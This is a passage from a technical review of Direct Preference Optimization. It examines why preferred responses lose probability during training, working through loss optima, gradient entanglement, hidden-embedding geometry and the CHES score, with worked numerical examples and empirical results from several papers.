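Suppose that A and C have a reward of 1, B and D have a reward of 0, and $\beta = 1$. Then $\pi^*$ gives A a probability of 0.535, B 0.148, C 0.268 and D 0.049, so A rises.

Even this ideal loss can require a preferred response to fall. The optimum lowers the probability of every response for which $e^{r/\beta}$ is below $Z(x)$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference model. If C had a reward of 2, A's probability would fall from 0.40 to 0.37. Raters would still prefer A to B, but C would be better than both. This displacement is benign because the RLHF objective requires it.

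### One equation for two probabilities

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, derive all the solutions for a prompt with a single pair. They use soft labels, which set the target probability of the preferred response winning to $1 - \varepsilon$ instead of 1, so that the loss has a minimum at a finite margin. The loss reaches this minimum whenever

$$\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) = \eta\, \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x), \qquad \eta = \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

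This is one equation for two unknown probabilities. In their example, $\beta = 1$, $\varepsilon = 1/11$, and the reference model gives the preferred response 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01, so $\eta = 20$. One solution is 0.4 and 0.02, where even the rejected response has become more likely. Another is 0.001 and 0.00005, where both have become less likely. (The paper prints 0.0002 for the last number, but that is a fifth of 0.001, not a twentieth.)

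On a graph with the two probabilities as axes, the solutions form a straight line. At one end, the probabilities are 0.952 and 0.048, which sum to 1. Toward the other end, both approach zero, so they can shrink by any common factor without changing the loss.

The line does not show that a fall is more likely than a rise. Measured in probability, about 98% of it lies above the preferred response's starting value of 0.02, but in log-probability the part above that value is about 3.9 units long and the part below is infinite. The solution closest to the reference model, by the KL divergence in the RLHF objective, gives the preferred response a probability of 0.0225, a small rise, and the rejected response 0.0011. Which solution a model reaches depends on how it is trained, which the equation does not describe.

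With ordinary hard labels, the loss has no such minimum, but Asadi and colleagues argue that the problem remains because practitioners stop training early. A run that stops at a given margin has reached only one of many policies with that margin.

More comparisons constrain the probabilities further, but not completely. If raters compare every pair among four responses to a prompt, the loss can determine the ratios among their probabilities. Their combined probability can still rise or fall, and the loss doesn't constrain how the rest is divided among unseen responses.

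### Optima that abandon the preferred responses

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) describes the optima exactly for hard labels in a simplified setting. The setting has no prompts, no response appears in more than one pair, and the model has a separate parameter for every response, so it can move each probability independently.

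They prove that a policy is a global optimum if and only if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response a probability above zero. (Strictly, training can only approach these policies, because a softmax never outputs exactly zero.) This condition puts almost no constraint on the probabilities of the preferred responses. In the four-response example, a policy that gives A all the probability is optimal, and so is one that gives A 0.0001 and D 0.9999.

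A larger $\beta$ does not rule out such policies, because the loss for a pair approaches zero as the margin grows for any $\beta$. Fisch and colleagues conclude that $\beta$ can slow convergence to a degenerate solution but cannot change that solution.

Hu, He and Wipf (2024) show in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that $\beta$ works as intended if every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Lowering $\beta$ then moves the optimum gradually from the reference model towards the single best response. In a dataset with one verdict per pair, however, every observed preference probability is 1, so the policies that minimise the loss don't depend on the reference model at any $\beta$. In practice, DPO models still stay similar to their reference models, which Hu and colleagues attribute to early stopping and other implicit limits on training.

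The theorem by Fisch and colleagues shows that bad optima exist, but good ones exist too. It assumes that pairs don't overlap, and when they do, the loss can require a preferred response to fall. Suppose that raters prefer A to B and B to C. B is the preferred response in the second pair, but the loss for the first pair can approach zero only if B's probability does too. Such overlap occurs in datasets that rank several responses to a prompt and use all the resulting pairs, but not in those with one pair per prompt.

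Assuming a separate parameter for every response is unrealistic, although Fisch and colleagues point out that models have billions of parameters and most pairs have only one or a few labels. They also analyse a model with shared parameters, in which a text's probability depends only on how often each word occurs in it. Suppose that raters prefer "the cat sat" to "the dog sat". Starting from equal weights for all words, gradient descent raises the weight of "cat", lowers that of "dog", and eventually gives nearly all the probability to "cat cat cat". The loss alone does not require this result, because raising the weights of "the" and "sat" along with that of "cat" would produce the same margin and could give "the cat sat" a probability of up to 1/27.

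### What the regulariser leaves out

The population loss keeps every response tied to the reference model, so something must go missing when training uses only labelled pairs. Guo and colleagues locate it by splitting the loss in two. Write $d = \hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_2)$ and $p = p(y_1 \succ y_2)$. Because $\log \sigma(d) - \log \sigma(-d) = d$, the loss for a pair, counting both orders, is

$$-p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-d) = -\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) d \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[-\log \sigma(d) - \log \sigma(-d)\Bigr]$$

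Only the term with $p$, the optimiser, depends on the raters' preferences. Averaged over all pairs, it becomes $-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[s(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)]$, where the score $s(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a random response from $\mu$, minus one half. The term in square brackets, the regulariser, is lowest at $d = 0$, when the probabilities of both responses have changed by the same factor.

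Over all pairs, the regulariser reaches its minimum only if the trained model equals the reference model, but over labelled pairs alone, it also does so if both responses in every pair have become a thousand times less likely. Guo and colleagues identify this as the cause of underdetermination. The optimiser term doesn't prevent a joint fall either. The scores of the labelled responses average zero, so subtracting the same amount from all their log-probabilities leaves the term unchanged.

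Since the regulariser needs no labels, it could in principle cover all responses, while the optimiser uses only the labelled ones. Guo and colleagues prove what follows if $\mu$ covers every response and this combined loss has an optimum. There is then a constant $\kappa$ such that the ratio $\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ at the optimum is

- equal to $\kappa$ for every unseen response and for labelled responses with a score of zero,
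- above $\kappa$ for labelled responses with a positive score,
- below $\kappa$ for labelled responses with a negative score.

If there is only one pair, the preferred response must become more likely. It has the highest ratio of all responses, and the ratios average one under the reference model, so its ratio must exceed one. With more labelled responses, a response with a slightly positive score can still become less likely, because $\kappa$ may be below one.

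With a suitable weight on the regulariser, the combined loss has the same gradient as DPO with every unlabelled pair counted as a tie. In the four-response example, with one verdict for A over B, equal weight on all pairs and $\beta = 1$, the only optimum gives A 0.587, B 0.153, C 0.173 and D 0.087. C and D each keep 87% of their original probability, so a policy like policy 2, which moves most of the probability to D, is no longer optimal. If the regulariser has less than a third of the weight used here, the combined loss in this example has no optimum because it can fall without limit. Computing the full regulariser over all responses is infeasible for a language model, so the PRO method from the same paper approximates it.

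### An objective that ignores unseen responses

Pipano and colleagues show from another direction how little the loss contains about unseen responses. They consider an altered RLHF objective, in which the penalty for moving away from the reference model covers only the set $S_x$ of responses that the dataset contains for the prompt:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_{y \in S_x} \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

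Putting an optimum of this objective into the Bradley–Terry model gives exactly the DPO loss, whether or not the objective also penalises changes to unseen responses. At an optimum, moving a little probability from one response in the pair to the other cannot improve the objective. This condition involves only the rewards and penalties of these two responses, so it relates rewards to probabilities as the original derivation does.

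It makes a large difference to the optima, however. Write $r_{\max}$ for the highest reward among unseen responses. If no response in the dataset has a higher reward than this, the optimal probability of each response in $S_x$ is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{e}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

All the remaining probability goes to unseen responses with reward $r_{\max}$. The exponential is at most one, so every response in the dataset, preferred or rejected, keeps at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its reference probability. The factor $1/e$ appears because the penalty on a single response, $\pi \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is lowest at $\pi = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/e$, not at $\pi = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. In the full KL divergence, the responses that gain the lost probability add to the penalty, but here they add nothing.

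For the four responses with rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, and with only A and B in the dataset, the two objectives have these optima at $\beta = 1$:

| | A (preferred) | B (rejected) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Optimum with the full penalty | 0.535 | 0.148 | 0.268 | 0.049 |
| Optimum with a penalty on A and B only | 0.147 | 0.041 | 0.812 | 0 |

The margin between A and B is 1 in both cases, so the DPO loss is the same. The probability of A rises under one objective and falls by almost two thirds under the other.

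The $1/e$ bound depends on some unseen response being at least as good as those in the dataset, which is plausible for most prompts but not all. If the preferred response's reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ by more than $\beta$, that response becomes more likely even under the altered objective. This might happen with a short factual question that has one standard answer.

The bound applies to optima of the altered objective, not to every policy that minimises the DPO loss. The policy with the full penalty in the table minimises the same loss but raises the probability of A. Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that their results on displacement cover optimal solutions, not how the optimisation algorithm behaves. Their lemmas therefore show only that the loss allows DPO training to solve the altered objective.

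### Must the average implicit reward fall?

An argument in *From r to Q* appears to prove that a fall is unavoidable. Rafailov and colleagues start from an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

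The left side is the average implicit reward of responses sampled from the reference model. This average starts at zero and must fall as soon as the trained model differs from the reference model, because the right side is then negative.

The identity holds for any change to a model, whatever the training method, including changes that make the preferred response more likely. In the four-response example, policy 1 raises the probability of A, but the average implicit reward is still negative, as the identity requires. Only A and B have nonzero implicit rewards, so the average is $0.4 \times 0.405 - 0.3 \times 1.099 = -0.167$.

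Rafailov and colleagues accept that the identity alone does not determine what happens to preferred responses, but they note that practitioners commonly fine-tune a model on those responses and then use it as the reference model. If this model's samples have the same distribution as the preferred responses, the average over reference samples is also the average over preferred responses, so that average must fall.

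This depends on how well the fine-tuning has worked. If $q$ is the distribution of preferred responses, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

Preferred responses lose log-probability on average exactly when the trained model fits them worse than the reference model did. After perfect fine-tuning, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is zero, so any further change makes the fit worse and the average must fall, though individual preferred responses may rise. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves room for a better fit, so preferred responses can still gain log-probability on average.

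In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the probability of preferred responses fell when DPO followed supervised fine-tuning. When they skipped that step, the implicit rewards of preferred responses stayed above zero. Both runs used the DPO loss, so the loss by itself can't have forced the decline.

### Models that cannot represent the rewards

Most of these results assume that a model can give any probability to any response. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can represent only some combinations of probabilities. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyses the consequences. An estimator is misspecified if none of the models it can choose from matches the process that generated the data.

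Minimising the DPO loss provably selects the implicit rewards whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, among those the model can express. Closeness is measured by a sum of KL divergences over pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs in the data. If the model can express the true rewards, the result is the RLHF optimum. Otherwise, the result depends on which pairs are common in the data.

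In their example, three responses $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The model has a single parameter $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it cannot make $a_1$ more likely without making $a_2$ less likely. Suppose that the data are unlimited and free of labelling errors, and that almost all the comparisons are between $a_1$ and $a_3$. Raters usually prefer $a_1$ to $a_3$, so the best fit has a positive $\theta$. This makes $a_2$ less likely, even though it has the highest reward and usually wins against both others. At $\beta = 10$, its probability drops from 0.333 to about 0.301, and the expected reward drops from 2 to about 1.97.

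Whether the probability of $a_2$ falls depends on the mix of comparisons. If all three kinds are equally common, $\theta$ is negative and the probability rises. It falls only when comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_3$ outnumber each of the other two kinds by more than about 3.65 to one. A model that could set all three probabilities freely would raise $a_2$ in either case. In this example, the loss forces the best response down only when the model is restricted and the data are lopsided.

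This is compatible with the analysis by Fisch and colleagues, which treats language models as flexible enough to move each probability separately. A model may have enough parameters to fit every preference in a dataset of a few thousand pairs and still be unable to represent the correct rewards of all possible responses.

Limits on training have a similar effect to limits on the model. Hu and colleagues trained small policies over three responses with DPO and with the RLHF objective, and added the same penalty, a form of weight decay, to both. Without it, the two methods gave nearly the same policy, but the policies differed more as the penalty grew. Early stopping, another limit on training, keeps DPO away from its degenerate optima but also removes the guarantee that the result is the RLHF optimum.

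For a single pair and a flexible model, the loss allows the preferred response's probability to fall but does not require it. A rise would lower the loss just as well, so the frequent falls must come from how training updates the model.

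## What in the gradient pushes the preferred response down?

Training changes a model in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In a language model, the preferred and rejected responses share parameters, so a DPO step that lowers the rejected response's probability also changes the preferred response's probability, sometimes lowering it. If every response had its own separate parameter, a step on a single pair would always raise the preferred response's probability.

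### One free number per answer

Take a model that answers one prompt with a single token and stores a separate adjustable logit for each token, a logit being the score that the softmax turns into a probability. Raising the logit of token $j$ slightly changes the log-probability of $y^+$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \ln \pi(y^+)}{\partial\, \mathrm{logit}_j} = \mathbb{1}[j = y^+] - \pi(j)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[j = y^+]$ is 1 if $j$ is the preferred token and 0 otherwise. The same formula holds for $y^-$. The DPO loss depends on the difference between the two log-probabilities, and in that difference the terms $\pi(j)$ cancel. What remains is $+1$ for the preferred logit, $-1$ for the rejected one and zero for all others. One step therefore adds a small amount $\delta$ to the preferred logit and subtracts $\delta$ from the rejected one. The size of $\delta$ is the learning rate times $\beta$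 times $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, so steps shrink as the margin grows.

To first order, the preferred log-probability then changes by

$$\Delta \ln \pi(y^+) \approx \delta\,\bigl(1 - \pi(y^+) + \pi(y^-)\bigr)$$

This factor is always positive, because $\pi(y^+)$ is below one. In the example with four responses, A starts at 0.40 and B at 0.30, so the factor is 0.9. A step with $\delta = 0.1$ raises A to 0.436. If training continues until the margin is 1.504, the same as for policies 1 and 2, the probabilities become 0.658 for A, 0.110 for B, 0.155 for C and 0.078 for D. Policy 2, in which most of the probability has moved to D, has the same loss, but these steps can never produce it because they leave the logits of C and D unchanged, which keeps C twice as likely as D.

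A real language model computes the logit of a token $z$ as the inner product $\langle \mathbf{W}_z, \mathbf{h}_x \rangle$. The hidden embedding $\mathbf{h}_x$ is a vector that represents the prompt, and the unembedding $\mathbf{W}_z$ is a vector stored for each token in the vocabulary. Razin and colleagues prove that if training changes only the unembeddings and keeps $\mathbf{h}_x$ fixed, the result for free logits carries over, multiplied by $\|\mathbf{h}_x\|^2$. Because each token has its own unembedding, the preferred token still can't lose probability at any point in training. Its probability can therefore fall on a single pair only if training changes something that both responses use.

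### How one gradient drags on the other

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out what happens for any model. Write $g^+$ for the gradient of the preferred log-probability, a long list of numbers that gives, for each parameter, how fast that log-probability rises when the parameter does. Write $g^-$ for the gradient of the rejected log-probability. A DPO step moves the parameters by $\delta\,(g^+ - g^-)$, and the two log-probabilities change by approximately

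$$\Delta \ln \pi(y^+ \mid x) \approx \delta\,\bigl(\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^- \rangle\bigr)$$

$$\Delta \ln \pi(y^- \mid x) \approx \delta\,\bigl(\langle g^+, g^- \rangle - \|g^-\|^2\bigr)$$

The inner product $\langle g^+, g^- \rangle$ appears in both lines. It measures how much a step that makes one response more likely also makes the other more likely, and it's large when the two responses depend on the same parameters in the same way. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* derives the same equations for continuous-time training. It calls $\|g^+\|^2$, which pushes the preferred response up, self-reinforcement, and $\langle g^+, g^- \rangle$, which pulls it down, coupling drag.

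The preferred response falls when the inner product of the two gradients exceeds the squared length of its own. Suppose that $g^+$ has length 1, $g^-$ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.7. The inner product is $1 \times 2 \times 0.7 = 1.4$. In units of $\delta$, the preferred log-probability changes by $1 - 1.4 = -0.4$ and the rejected one by $1.4 - 4 = -2.6$. The gap between them still grows by 2.2, so the loss improves. Other lengths and angles give other outcomes:

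| Length of $g^+$ | Length of $g^-$ | Cosine | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 | +0.4 | −3.4 | +3.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −2.6 | +2.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 | +2.6 | +0.4 | +2.2 |

The gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses can't shrink, because it changes by $\delta\,\|g^+ - g^-\|^2$, which is never negative. The two probabilities can rise or fall together, but the preferred response's probability can't fall while the rejected one's rises.

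Dividing the condition by the lengths of both gradients shows that the preferred response's probability falls when the cosine between the gradients exceeds the preferred gradient's length divided by the rejected gradient's length. If those lengths are 1 and 2, the cosine must exceed 0.5. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so however similar the two responses are, the preferred one's probability can fall only if the rejected gradient is longer. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) also show this in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*.

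Both conditions are common in practice. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* finds that the cosine is typically positive during fine-tuning, and Yuan and colleagues often found the rejected gradient to be longer. One likely reason is that the softmax gives an unlikely token a longer gradient than a likely one. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the squared length of the gradient in the logits is 0.02 for a token with probability 0.9 and 1.62 for a token with probability 0.1. The rejected response's gradient therefore tends to grow as training makes that response less likely. This would fit a run in which Jian and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model. The preferred log-probability rose slowly at first and then declined, and its gradient term, $\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^- \rangle$, went from positive to negative.

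The learning rate, $\beta$ and the current margin affect only $\delta$, so for a small step they change how fast the preferred response's log-probability moves but not its direction. The condition for it to fall is the same for every loss that depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on human comparisons of summaries, both log-probabilities tended to decline under DPO and under R-DPO, a variant that corrects for length. Losses that weight the two gradients unequally shift the threshold, and several remedies work this way.

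These equations describe one small step of plain gradient descent. Common optimisers such as RMSProp rescale the step for each parameter separately, which alters the relevant lengths and angles. These also change during training, so *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* uses the equations to determine the direction of change at a given moment, not to predict whole training runs.

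### Why shared words can fall

The condition leaves open why the two gradients should point the same way. One source is text that both responses contain. Yuan and colleagues analyse pairs that are identical except for one token in the middle, and find three different effects along the preferred response:

- Before the differing token, nothing changes. The context and the next token are the same in both responses, so the upward and downward pushes cancel exactly.
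- At the differing token, the preferred token gains, as with free logits.
- After the differing token, the shared tokens lose probability in the preferred response.

The loss in the last part depends on an assumption from earlier work by Pal and colleagues, that the model assigns each shared token at least as high a probability after the preferred word as after the rejected one. Suppose the next word in both responses is "sentiment", the model gives it a probability of 0.9 after "positive" and 0.8 after "negative", and there is only one alternative word. The preferred response pushes the logit of "sentiment" up by 0.1 (one minus its probability), and the rejected response pushes it down by 0.2. If both contexts share these logits, the logit of "sentiment" falls by 0.1 and that of the alternative rises by 0.1. The log-probability of "sentiment" in the preferred response then changes by −0.02.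 At the differing position, if "positive" has a probability of 0.9 and "negative" 0.1, the log-probability of "positive" rises by $1 - 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.2$. More than ten shared tokens like "sentiment" would outweigh this gain and make the preferred response as a whole less likely.

Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred response gave the correct label and the rejected response gave the opposite one, in several formats. The probability of the preferred response rose when the answer was a single word, fell when it was "Positive sentiment", and fell further when it was "Positive sentiment based on my judgement". The cosine similarity between the two responses' gradients was negative for single words. It was positive for the longer answers and increased with the length of the shared ending. Token by token, the gradients for "positive"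 and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the identical words were almost parallel.

Razin and colleagues observed the probability of preferred responses falling in larger models even with single-token answers, which the evidence above suggests are safe. Shared text can't explain these falls.

### The geometry of a single token

Their explanation is that training also moves the hidden embedding. To analyse this, they use the unconstrained features model, which treats every hidden embedding as a parameter that training can adjust directly, alongside the unembeddings. This leaves out the architecture of a real network, where embeddings are the outputs of many layers with shared weights. Unlike the frozen-embedding case, however, the model lets the hidden embedding move, and all tokens' logits depend on that same embedding.

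A DPO step on a single pair of tokens moves $\mathbf{h}_x$ in the direction $\mathbf{W}_{y^+} - \mathbf{W}_{y^-}$, toward the preferred unembedding and away from the rejected one. Write $\bar{\mathbf{W}} = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\mathbf{W}_z$ for the average unembedding, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The derivation in Razin and colleagues then gives a rate of change proportional to

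$$\bigl\langle \mathbf{W}_{y^+} - \bar{\mathbf{W}},\; \mathbf{W}_{y^+} - \mathbf{W}_{y^-} \bigr\rangle \;+\; \bigl(1 - \pi(y^+ \mid x) + \pi(y^- \mid x)\bigr)\,\|\mathbf{h}_x\|^2$$

The part with $\|\mathbf{h}_x\|^2$ comes from updating the unembeddings and repeats the free-logit result. The inner product comes from updating the hidden embedding and can be negative.

A toy case with one-dimensional vectors shows how the preferred response can lose probability. Let the unembeddings be 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes", and let the hidden embedding be 0.1. The three probabilities are then 0.342, 0.378 and 0.280, and the average unembedding, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.818. Training to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding by $1 - 2 = -1$ per unit of step size. This lowers the probability of "Never" most, but it also lowers that of "No", whose unembedding is above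 the average. The log-probability of "No" changes at a rate of −0.182 and that of "Never" at −1.182, so the gap between them widens and the loss falls. All the lost probability goes to "Yes".

Theorem 1 in Razin and colleagues expands the inner product and picks out what makes the fall steeper:

$$\langle \mathbf{W}_{y^+}, \mathbf{W}_{y^-} \rangle \;+ \sum_{z \neq y^+, y^-} \pi(z \mid x)\, \langle \mathbf{W}_z,\, \mathbf{W}_{y^+} - \mathbf{W}_{y^-} \rangle$$

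The expression is large when the preferred and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings, and when the unembeddings of other likely tokens point in the direction the hidden embedding moves. The gradient step then shifts probability from the preferred token to those other tokens.

It is tempting to read the theorem as a proof that similarity alone makes the preferred token fall. The exact formula is more restrictive. If the two unembeddings have the same length $L$, the terms that involve only them add up to

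$$\bigl(1 - \pi(y^+ \mid x) + \pi(y^- \mid x)\bigr)\bigl(L^2 - \langle \mathbf{W}_{y^+}, \mathbf{W}_{y^-} \rangle\bigr)$$

which is never negative. Similarity then removes the upward push without reversing it, and only the other tokens can turn the balance. Similarity can make the preferred token fall by itself only if the rejected unembedding is longer, as in the toy case. This mirrors the general condition on gradients.

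### From tokens to whole responses: the CHES score

For responses of several tokens, the model computes a hidden embedding at every position. Write $\mathbf{h}^+_k$ for the one from which it predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred response, and $\mathbf{h}^-_k$ likewise for the rejected response. Theorem 3 in Razin and colleagues shows that, besides the effects of the first token, the preferred log-probability falls faster the larger this quantity is:

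$$\sum_{k} \sum_{k'} \alpha^-_{k,k'}\, \langle \mathbf{h}^+_k, \mathbf{h}^-_{k'} \rangle \;-\; \sum_{k} \sum_{k'} \alpha^+_{k,k'}\, \langle \mathbf{h}^+_k, \mathbf{h}^+_{k'} \rangle$$

The double sum with $\alpha^-$ compares every position in the preferred response with every position in the rejected one, and is the part of $\langle g^+, g^- \rangle$ that comes from the unembeddings. The double sum with $\alpha^+$ compares the preferred response with itself, and is the corresponding part of $\|g^+\|^2$. Theorem 3 is therefore the entanglement condition written out for this model.

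The coefficients lie between −2 and 2 and depend on the model's predictions. Each is the inner product of the corrections at two positions. The correction at a position is the vector that is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for all others, minus the predicted probabilities, and it is the change that would make the actual token more likely. A coefficient is positive when the two corrections are similar.

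Computing all the coefficients would be cumbersome, and Razin and colleagues set every one of them to 1. What is left is the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+, y^-) = \Bigl\langle \sum_k \mathbf{h}^+_k,\; \sum_{k'} \mathbf{h}^-_{k'} \Bigr\rangle - \Bigl\| \sum_k \mathbf{h}^+_k \Bigr\|^2$$

The score represents each response as one vector, the sum of its hidden embeddings. It takes the inner product of the two sums, which is high when they are long and point the same way, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred sum, so that a pair of identical responses scores zero. This has the same form as the entanglement condition, with sums of embeddings in place of gradients. For example, if the preferred sum has length 1, the dispreferred sum has length 2, and their cosine is 0.7, the score is $1.4 - 1 = 0.4$. Scoring all pairs takes one pass of the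 model over the dataset and no training.

Setting the coefficients to 1 is a rough approximation. Across three models and two datasets, a little over 69% of them were positive on average, so the approximation may give nearly a third the wrong sign. The score is therefore justified only if it predicts what happens in training.

### Does the score predict the fall?

Razin and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback and on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with 9,691 human comparisons, using OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. For each model, they ranked the pairs by CHES score and took five subsets of 512 pairs, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each subset with DPO and measured how the average log-probability of the preferred responses in that subset changed.

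On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by score percentile exactly matched ranking them by how much probability the preferred responses lost, in every model tested. In the subsets with low scores, the preferred responses gained probability. AlpacaFarm gave similar results, as did training with IPO instead of DPO.

In the same test, two simpler measures of similarity showed no relation to the fall. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. Pal and colleagues had linked small edit distances to the fall. The other was the inner product between the last hidden embeddings of the two responses. In almost all the subsets ranked by either measure, the preferred responses became more likely on average.

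Each run made a single pass over 512 pairs in batches of 32, which is only 16 updates. Preferred responses usually became more likely over these short runs, unless the subset consisted of pairs with high scores. The test therefore shows which pairs push preferred responses down early in training, but not how much their probability would change in a long run.

The score also depends heavily on length. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses in UltraFeedback were positive, so the summed embeddings of longer responses have larger norms. In the extreme case where every embedding is the same unit vector, a pair with $n^+$ preferred and $n^-$ rejected tokens scores $n^+(n^- - n^+)$. A preferred response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 would score 5,000, and swapping the lengths would give −7,500, regardless of content. The actual pairs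 follow this pattern, with longer rejected responses at the top of the ranking and longer preferred responses at the bottom.

Without a comparison against length alone, the test can't separate the contribution of similarity from that of length. The influence of length isn't necessarily a flaw, since a longer rejected response contributes more terms to its gradient, and a longer rejected gradient is what a fall requires. But preferred responses tend to be the longer ones in common datasets, so length can hardly explain why they so often lose probability. For filtering safety data, Razin and colleagues use a version that divides out the lengths:

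$$\overline{\mathrm{CHES}}_x(y^+, y^-) = \frac{1}{|y^+||y^-|} \Bigl\langle \sum_k \mathbf{h}^+_k,\; \sum_{k'} \mathbf{h}^-_{k'} \Bigr\rangle - \frac{1}{|y^+|^2}\Bigl\| \sum_k \mathbf{h}^+_k \Bigr\|^2$$

This compares average embeddings instead of sums, and in the extreme case above it is zero for every pair.

### Rival explanations

Earlier papers had attributed the fall to small models, large datasets, near-identical responses or prior fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues designed their single-prompt experiment to remove as many of these factors as possible. Each run used one pair of single-token answers and a model of up to eight billion parameters. They kept only runs in which the loss fell at all 100 steps. In every setting, the preferred token lost probability at some stage.

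These numbers, however, give the largest drop between any two steps of a run, not the change from start to finish. In Llama-3-8B, the drop of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03 began at a peak, after "Yes" had gained 0.53 on average in the first five steps. In four of the six combinations of model and token pair, the preferred token ended the run well above its starting probability. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.96 to 0.27, but at the last step it was still 0.18 higher than at the start. A lasting fall is plausible only for "No" over "Never" in OLMo-1B and "Yes" over "No" in Llama-3-8B.

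Most of these runs don't count as likelihood displacement because the fall doesn't last. But they show that the gradient of a single pair can lower the preferred token's probability while the loss keeps improving, so a fall doesn't require many examples, long responses or a small model. They are weaker evidence of how often a single pair produces a net fall in that probability.

**Limited capacity.** The preferred response can lose probability even when the model has enough capacity to fit the data. Tajwar and colleagues attributed the fall partly to models that lack the capacity to raise one response while lowering the other, but a model with eight billion parameters can surely represent a preference for "Yes" over "No". The fall depends on the responses sharing parameters, which they do in a model of any size. Limited capacity can still contribute separately, as in the one-parameter example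 by Gopalan and colleagues.

**Small edit distance.** The analysis of shared endings and the GPT-2 experiment support Pal and colleagues' explanation for the pairs they studied, in which the responses differ in a word or two and then continue identically, as corrected and uncorrected versions of a maths solution do. But preferred responses can lose probability even when the pair has no text in common, as with single-token answers. Edit distance also failed to predict the fall on ordinary datasets. Near-identical pairs are probably too rare in most chat datasets for it to be informative, and two texts with few words in common can still have similar hidden embeddings.

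Rafailov and colleagues had argued that preferred responses become less likely because the reference model has already learned to imitate them during supervised fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues repeated their experiment with base models that had not been fine-tuned this way, and the preferred token's probability again dropped at some point in every setting. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.94 to 0.10. But in five of the six settings, the preferred token's probability finished above its starting point in all the runs they kept, and in the sixth it did so in at least five of seven runs. A temporary fall therefore doesn't require supervised fine-tuning, though fine-tuning may still make lasting falls more likely.

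The gradient condition suggests why fine-tuning on the preferred responses would make their probability fall during later preference training. Fine-tuning makes their tokens likely, and likely tokens have small gradients. The preferred response's gradient then does less to raise its own probability, while the rejected response can keep its larger gradient. In the summarisation runs by Rafailov and colleagues, the probability of preferred responses fell after fine-tuning but not without it, which fits this account. *Gradient-Gated DPO* likewise shows the log-probabilities of both responses declining in Pythia-410M after the switch from SFT to DPO.

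In 2024, Ren and Sutherland proposed a squeezing effect, in which pushing down an unlikely response moves probability to whatever is already most likely, taking it away from the preferred response. They derived the effect for a model with a fixed hidden embedding. Razin and colleagues prove that, in that setting, the upward push on the preferred token more than offsets this loss. The squeezing effect may still determine where lost probability goes, but it can explain the loss only if the embeddings also change or there is some other form of sharing.

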